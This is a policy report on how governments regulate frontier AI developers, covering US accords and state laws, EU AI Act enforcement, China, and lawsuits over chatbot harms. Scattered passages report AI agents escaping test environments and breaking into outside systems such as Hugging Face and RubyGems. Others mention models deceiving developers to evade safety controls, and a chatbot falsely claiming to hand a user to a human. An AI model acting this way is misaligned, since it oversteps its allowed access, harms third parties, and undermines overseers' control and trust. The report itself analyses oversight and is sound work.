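On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into computer systems without permission. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

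Trump called the document "morally binding", but it includes no penalty and puts no agency in charge, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes. The document also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. It says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

Government officials and the companies met on 3 December and agreed on some dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

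- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It is also to announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

These dates make the promises easier to check because the public can see whether the announcements appear on time. But hiring an auditor four weeks after the meeting doesn't show how much access the auditor will get.

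President Biden got similar promises from AI companies in 2023, including on security testing and labelling AI-generated content. Researchers and journalists later found progress on several of them, but according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, it isn't clear that the companies acted because of the pledge. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would keep their commitments under Trump, only some explicitly said yes.

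The 2026 signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since competitors would be agreeing on how to develop their products. A statute requiring the same controls would reduce the companies' antitrust risk, because each would be complying with the law rather than with an agreement among rivals.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Department of War. They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to consult companies, religious organisations and others and report on AI's risks and opportunities.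 Some of these officials run agencies that can investigate companies or buy from them, but the announcement gave the Force no power over developers.

### What the state laws make developers disclose

California became the first state to legally require frontier developers to have a safety plan when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It puts heavier duties on "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

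A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. It must also send the state its assessments of those risks, including risks from internal deployment, so the law covers models that the public can't yet use (ZwillGen, 2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk must come from one of a few causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

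SB 53 lets developers write their own plans. Officials can punish a company for failing to publish a plan, misleading the public or breaking the plan's promises, but they have no say over whether those promises are good enough. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise less. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 document separate from its own safety policy, which is consistent with that advice, though a company might also separate the two to make each easier to read.

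California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York allows 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours but shortens this to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California has a similar 24-hour rule for emergencies.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. California's law covers catastrophes, as well as any loss of control or theft of model weights that injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign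 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. California's law might not require a developer to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived the developer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that federal agencies have since published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government.

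In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act drops the ban and follows California's disclosure model. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with a similar ban, in 2024. Neither bill would have required a licence, since the developer would have judged the risk first, but either would have made some releases illegal.

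### Auditing the developers

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as a move from trusting a developer's own documents to verifying them. According to Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

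An audit of this kind tests whether the developer follows its plan. If the plan requires biological weapons tests before every release, the auditor can ask for the results, but a developer whose plan omits such tests can pass without running any. The audit therefore gives developers a reason to follow their plans but not to make those plans demanding.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope for more work. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wants his state to regulate frontier AI, raised this conflict of interest at a debate on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures and against which standard. He has a point, since accountants can audit a company's books because they share detailed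 rules on what counts as revenue, whereas experts still disagree about how to show that a model is safe.

California's two auditor laws create a process to validate auditors. This process could keep unqualified firms out of the market, but it does not oblige developers to hire an auditor.

Members of Congress have considered a stronger version in a discussion draft from June 2026. It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each violation could have brought a fine of up to $1 million per day. California's $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A daily fine of that size would reach $365 million in a year, enough to change the decision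 of all but the richest developers.

### The dispute over preemption

The same draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Developers and the Trump administration have wanted a restriction like this since state legislatures began to write AI laws. They argue that companies operating nationwide shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules.

The Constitution places valid federal law above state law, so Congress can preempt state AI rules by passing a statute, but it has not done so. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption also failed to attach it to another unrelated bill, and then considered adding it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

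Because a president can't repeal state laws by order, Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, responded that the commission has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

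Legal challenges may weaken state AI laws even without a court victory. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's law in court. The law covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than frontier models in particular. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any judge had ruled. The change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone, because Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

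In Utah, the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, HB 286, and considered it "unfixable". The bill would have covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued them. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but it probably mattered because it came from a Republican president and Republicans control Utah's legislature. Fiefia has since beaten a sitting senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

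The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Section 9(b) would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

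On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make federal law a floor, which states could exceed, instead of a ceiling. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, a state could require them within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. Under the floor, the 72-hour limit would also replace California's 15-day limit. The outline leaves some difficult cases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and its companion article on EPIC. If a state demands faster reports but counts fewer events as incidents, someone must decide whether the state or federal law is more protective.

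Schruers's trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. Schruers also argues that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. That is a good argument about laws on chatbots or hiring software, which affect thousands of companies, but a weak one against the three frontier laws, which use nearly the same definitions and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

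Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their majorities will let them hold hearings, subpoena developers and block a federal ceiling they oppose. Passing a law will be harder because most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

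Trahan may advance her version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive law within a year. State legislatures may act sooner, since Democrats also gained full control of six more states.

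### Arguments over licensing

Under the disclosure laws, a developer can publish an honest but inadequate plan, report a serious danger in its new model and still release the model. A licensing requirement would let officials judge the danger while they can still prevent it, and would give the developer a reason to solve the problem before applying.

Another argument for a licensing law is that it could at least require officials to apply known tests and explain their decisions. In June 2026, they delayed GPT-5.6 and had Fable 5 withdrawn without published standards. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans said the government had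 done too little to regulate AI. That shows general support for stricter rules, but respondents weren't choosing between a licence and an audit.

Critics fear that large developers could shape a licence to keep smaller rivals out, because they can afford the tests and lawyers and know more than the officials who would write the standards. Supporters can answer that a high threshold would exempt small companies. But that exemption would shrink as computing became cheaper and more companies crossed 10^26 FLOP, unless the regulator kept raising the threshold. The exemption also wouldn't stop officials from growing too friendly with the few companies they oversee, though publishing their decisions would make favouritism easier to notice. Lighter rules have a similar weakness, since under an audit law the developer pays its own auditor.

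The government may also lack the expertise to judge frontier models. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report. Congress could raise the budget. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, on average ten times its current funding. Finding staff would be harder, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up shares in Anthropic to run CAISI in April 2026. He lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company.

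His removal also illustrates the danger of political abuse. A federal judge found that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and it might use licensing to do so again. Supporters reply that a statute could limit the grounds for refusal to safety, require written reasons and guarantee a quick appeal. Officials already exert pressure without those protections. But a developer refused a licence would lose sales while it appealed, and even Anthropic's first relief in court took about four weeks. The risk of political abuse is the hardest objection to answer in the United States of 2026. A power to block would be less open to abuse than a licence, because officials would have to make a decision and defend it, and could not punish a company just by leaving its application unanswered.

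Reviews can delay releases, and the rules can become outdated. OpenAI complained that limited releases keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems and from ordinary customers. The delay from a review could also help foreign competitors. A time limit would reduce the harm. The best Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a 30-day review would use up roughly a seventh of that lead, and the developer could keep working on its next model in the meantime. Technical requirements written into a statute could be out of date within a year. Congress could instead set the general duty and let the regulator revise the tests, though giving officials more discretion would make political abuse easier.

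### One developer's path to release

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It had $800 million in revenue in 2026, has customers in New York and Illinois, and wants to start selling the model on 1 March 2027. It counts as a large developer in all three states.

1. It publishes a safety plan on its website. Because the laws are so similar, one document could meet most of the requirements in all three states. New York also requires it to register.

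2. While its staff use the model internally, it sends summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk to emergency management agencies in California and Illinois.

3. It decides whether to offer the model to the federal government. If it does, the NSA may designate it a covered frontier model and officials may test it for up to 30 days. The company can decline. It also has no duties under the White House Accord unless it chooses to join.

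4. By the day of release, it publishes a report on the model. In Illinois this includes the languages it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The company must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model.

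5. After release, it reports critical safety incidents by each state's deadline. Its first required audit comes in 2028.

None of these rules would let an authority refuse the release. The states receive the company's documents but don't approve them, and the federal testers don't decide whether the model is released. If the testers found the model alarming, the Commerce Department could send the company an "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received, with the same legal weaknesses. Officials could also phone the chief executive and ask for a delay, as they did with OpenAI.

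The state penalties would not stop the release either, and SB 53 gives California no power to take the model off sale. If the company sold the model without publishing a report on it, the state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the violation, about half a day of the company's revenue.

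## Regulating a developer based in another country

If the San Francisco company in the last example also sold its model in Europe, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could fine the company and remove the model from a market of about 450 million people. The Commission has had both powers since 2 August 2026.

### Models that the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it (CEPS, 2026). Developers must generally document their models, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

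Developers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which means risks of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. On the assumptions used earlier, about 2,900 H100s could complete a run of that size in 100 days. A developer may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute implies, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category.

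The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, on how to meet these duties. Signatories agree to produce a safety plan and a report on each model, much as SB 53 requires, and to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

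The developer sends its documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but can release the model without a license or prior approval.

### From information request to recall

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If they don't work, the Commission can use its formal powers.

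| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information request | Article 91 | Ask for documents and other information | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test the model, with help from independent experts | None reported |
| Corrective measures | Article 93 | Tell the developer to comply or to reduce a systemic risk | None reported |
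| Market restriction | Article 93 | Have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None reported |
| Fine | Article 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None reported |

The Commission can move to an evaluation if the answers to its request are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must give access to a model and how they can respond before the Commission fines them. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the text.

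The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model; these steps need only be "necessary and appropriate". On that wording, the Commission could restrict a model without testing it, though the developer would probably challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

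A recall would have little effect on an open-weight model. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but people could still download the weights. CEPS takes the case as proof that a legal representative in Europe is of little use once copies of a model are circulating.

### A fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

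A fine of $600 million would be 600 times California's maximum for a single violation, but only 11 days of the developer's revenue. If a fifth of that revenue, $4 billion a year, came from the EU, a ban would cost the developer as much as the fine in less than eight weeks, and the losses would continue for as long as the ban did. A ban is therefore the stronger threat, but the Commission has reason to hesitate because European companies and public services would lose a tool they rely on.

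The Commission does impose large fines on American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, while people injured by a product can claim compensation separately under the EU Product Liability Directive.

### The first four months of enforcement

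Before August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. In March an official complained that the larger developers hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic declined to discuss its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came too late (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). It then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. Months still passed before the EU could test Mythos, partly because of the American export order, according to The New Indian Express (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

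The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) described them on 26 August. Some of the requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal talks.

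The Commission then turned to break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models had got into three other organisations' systems. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; summarised in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the break-ins had affected anyone in the EU.

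KultureGeek, a small French technology site, reported in *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

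The Commission has therefore obtained information, but there is no public evidence so far that a developer has changed a model as a result. The Commission says the answers it received prove that its rules are working, but it won't describe those answers. It has also moved slowly. The US Commerce Department had Fable 5 offline within seven hours, whereas the Commission had not opened a formal case four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure.

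Staffing may be part of the reason. The New Indian Express reported that the AI Office had about 125 employees in October. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a slightly higher total, with only 40 working on AI safety. In July Fortune (2026) reported plans to add 38 people. The research group Pour Demain estimates in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office would need at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Commission is also building its own secure facilities for testing models, which would let it rely less on what developers choose to report.

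### Break-ins during tests

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, so OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't cover the break-ins. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies to a model that was supposed to stay in a closed environment and got out. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on sale. Four members of the European Parliament have complained that current rules leave Europeans unprotected before that moment.

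The European Commission replies that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, and that it can enforce them if a loss of control during testing affects the EU's internal market. The Act's wording gives this position some support, since Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's guidance also treats a model as the same model throughout its development, so a dangerous test could count against a model that the developer later sells in Europe. The argument is weaker for a model that the developer uses only internally, and no court has decided the question.

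The Commission may have an easier case on reporting, because it would not need to show that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. But the Commission had no power to fine anyone until August, and OpenAI could contest a penalty for something that happened before then.

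### China's control over its own developers

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. In practice, this includes most chatbots. The company first assesses its own model. Under a 2024 technical standard, it must check a sample of at least 1,000 answers and find at least 90% of them acceptable, with political content among the main concerns. It then files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can withhold registration, so this "filing" works much like a licence to deploy. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

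China's registration requirement doesn't apply to models that a company only researches or uses internally, or to services for people outside mainland China. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. For public releases, the requirement is stricter than anything in the United States or the EU, but it was designed more to control what Chinese people read than to prevent a catastrophe.

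On 15 July 2026 China added rules for services that imitate a human personality. A draft from December 2025 would have required such services to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and to hand the conversation to a person if a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, were going to disable custom humanlike agents as the rules approached. Disabling features before a deadline is better evidence that regulation influences companies than signing a code is.

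The Chinese government can also control developers without relying on AI law. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, even though the AI company had moved from China to Singapore.

China has little of this influence over American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so they have no sales there for Beijing to threaten. Beijing can affect them only indirectly, for example by restricting the supply of rare earths that chipmakers need.

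### Britain and South Korea

Britain has a well-funded testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier models. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A government update on AI in September 2026 listed no such bill, and a parliamentary committee called for one a week later.

Developers have preferred to have their models evaluated in Britain because its AI Security Institute has no regulatory power, according to Euronews (2026). The institute's findings can still lead to changes in a product. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, and that some had led to fixes. But the developer decides which findings to act on, and can stop sharing its models if it dislikes the results.

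South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users. Large ones without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life if it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and meets other criteria. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every half minute. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

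The law gives Korean officials a legal basis for asking questions and a local representative to ask. But if South Korea wanted to force a frontier developer to change, its position as a supplier of memory for AI chips would give it more power than the law does.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article for the way EU rules become global practice without a treaty. She argues that a company that wants to sell in Europe must meet European standards, and often finds it cheaper to make one product for everyone than a separate version for Europeans. Foreign governments may then copy the rules. The effect depends on several conditions, including a large market, a capable regulator and a product the company cannot easily divide by country. In a 2022 report on AI, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung thought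 parts of the AI Act were likely to have this effect, especially on large American technology companies.

Frontier AI meets the last condition only in part. Training is expensive, so a developer is unlikely to train one model for Europe and another for everyone else. A rule about training data or security during training could therefore change the model used worldwide. Access and features are much easier to divide, because the developer can switch them on or off by country.

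Developers' actions since 2023 fit this division fairly well. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Before restoring access, OpenAI gave users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training, but it added an age check only for Italians and a form for objecting to the use of personal data only for Europeans.

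Other companies delayed launches or withheld features. Concerns from the Irish privacy regulator delayed the EU launch of Google's chatbot Bard, now Gemini, until July 2023, almost four months after its American release. Claude's website became available in Europe in May 2024, ten months later than in the United States. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, denied companies and individuals in the EU the right to use the versions that could process images.

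All of these cases predate August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and they mostly involved privacy law. They show what developers do when European rules are unclear or burdensome, but not how developers respond to this Act. The effect of the Act's main requirements is also hard to isolate, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had safety plans before the EU required them.

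In a more recent case, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real women and children. The Commission then opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). X had already announced limits that month, some for all users and some only for places where such images were illegal. Britain, Indonesia and other countries had been pressing X too, so the worldwide limits can't be credited to the EU alone. Since 2 December the EU has also banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

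### Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The EU's power over American developers also depends on how much conflict with the United States it is willing to accept. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's technology law, from entering the United States. Bloomberg reports that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen the conflict.

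It is hard to tell how well the threats have worked. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, until December 2027 or later. But European companies had also asked for a delay, and the EU kept the Commission's powers over general-purpose models on schedule. The fine against Google in July also suggests that American pressure has not stopped enforcement. The pressure may still have made the Commission more cautious about which cases to open and when, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

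The United States can also block Europeans' access to a model without asking the EU. When the June export order cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commission could only assess the consequences and protest that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, used the episode to argue for buying more European cloud services and AI. That would make Europe less vulnerable to American orders but would not give it more control over American developers.

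In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed talks with the leading AI companies on how to "pace" the technology. The companies might agree to more than the AI Act can force on them. But they will compare any slowdown with what their Chinese rivals are doing, and the Commission has little influence in China.

Only the American and Chinese governments can each restrain developers at home and ask the other to do the same. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. They planned another exchange by November. An agreement to restrain developers in both countries could remove a common objection to strict rules, that the other country's developers would take the lead. It would also be more useful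 than rules imposed from abroad, because each government already has authority over its own developers' training and internal deployment. So far the two governments have agreed only on ways to communicate, which do not limit what developers in either country may train.

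## Making developers pay for harm

Someone injured by a frontier model can sue its developer without waiting for a regulator to act. In the United States, most of these claims rest on tort law, which makes people and companies pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. State courts developed most tort law, so the rules vary between states. Most of the rules also predate chatbots, so judges have to decide how far they apply to them.

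### A claim against a chatbot developer

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Adam had died by suicide at 16 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The family brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

A claimant first has to decide whom to sue. The Raines named OpenAI and Sam Altman. Madison Askins, who is suing over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, named Altman and six OpenAI companies in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). Claimants name several companies in a group because a judgment against one normally reaches only that company's assets. They can also sue a company that built a product on someone else's model.

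A negligence claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care. This is easier for a user than for someone a user attacked, because courts are reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime. The plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by claiming negligent entrustment, a doctrine that applies, for example, when someone lends a car to a driver they know is drunk.

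Claimants must next show breach, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The Raines allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, a safer design was practical. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, say that ChatGPT falsely told him it was handing him over to a human. Some claimants also argue that OpenAI broke a criminal law, which can itself establish negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts four cases that cite California's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide.

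The claimant must then prove causation. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that Adam had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that people he reached out to had ignored him. Chat logs give the family an unusually full record of what ChatGPT did, but a jury still has to decide what would have happened if Adam had not used it.

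If the family wins, the court can award damages for the family's losses. It can also award punitive damages to punish the defendant, but most states require proof of something worse than carelessness. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that a federal court in New York, in a case about online gambling, held that the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. A user who became dependent on a chatbot but was not physically hurt might therefore lose there.

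OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT and broke its terms of service, which forbid users from asking for advice about suicide. This defence is weak if the company could foresee that teenagers would ask anyway. It is no use against the victims of a shooting, who never agreed to the terms.

### Negligence, strict liability and the meaning of "product"

In a negligence case, the court judges how carefully the developer behaved. A developer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose under strict liability if its product was defective. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The difference between the two standards can be small in practice, because many courts call a design defective only if a safer one was feasible, and claimants prove that with much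 the same evidence they would use to prove carelessness.

Strict product liability applies only to products. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence, so developers have good reason to call their chatbots services.

The leading ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google, which had close ties to the company, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on Character Technologies' app. The company argued that strict liability did not apply because its app was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, rejected that argument and let most of the case go ahead.

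The judge distinguished the app's design from what its characters said. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that she treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about features such as the lack of age checks. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages as speech.

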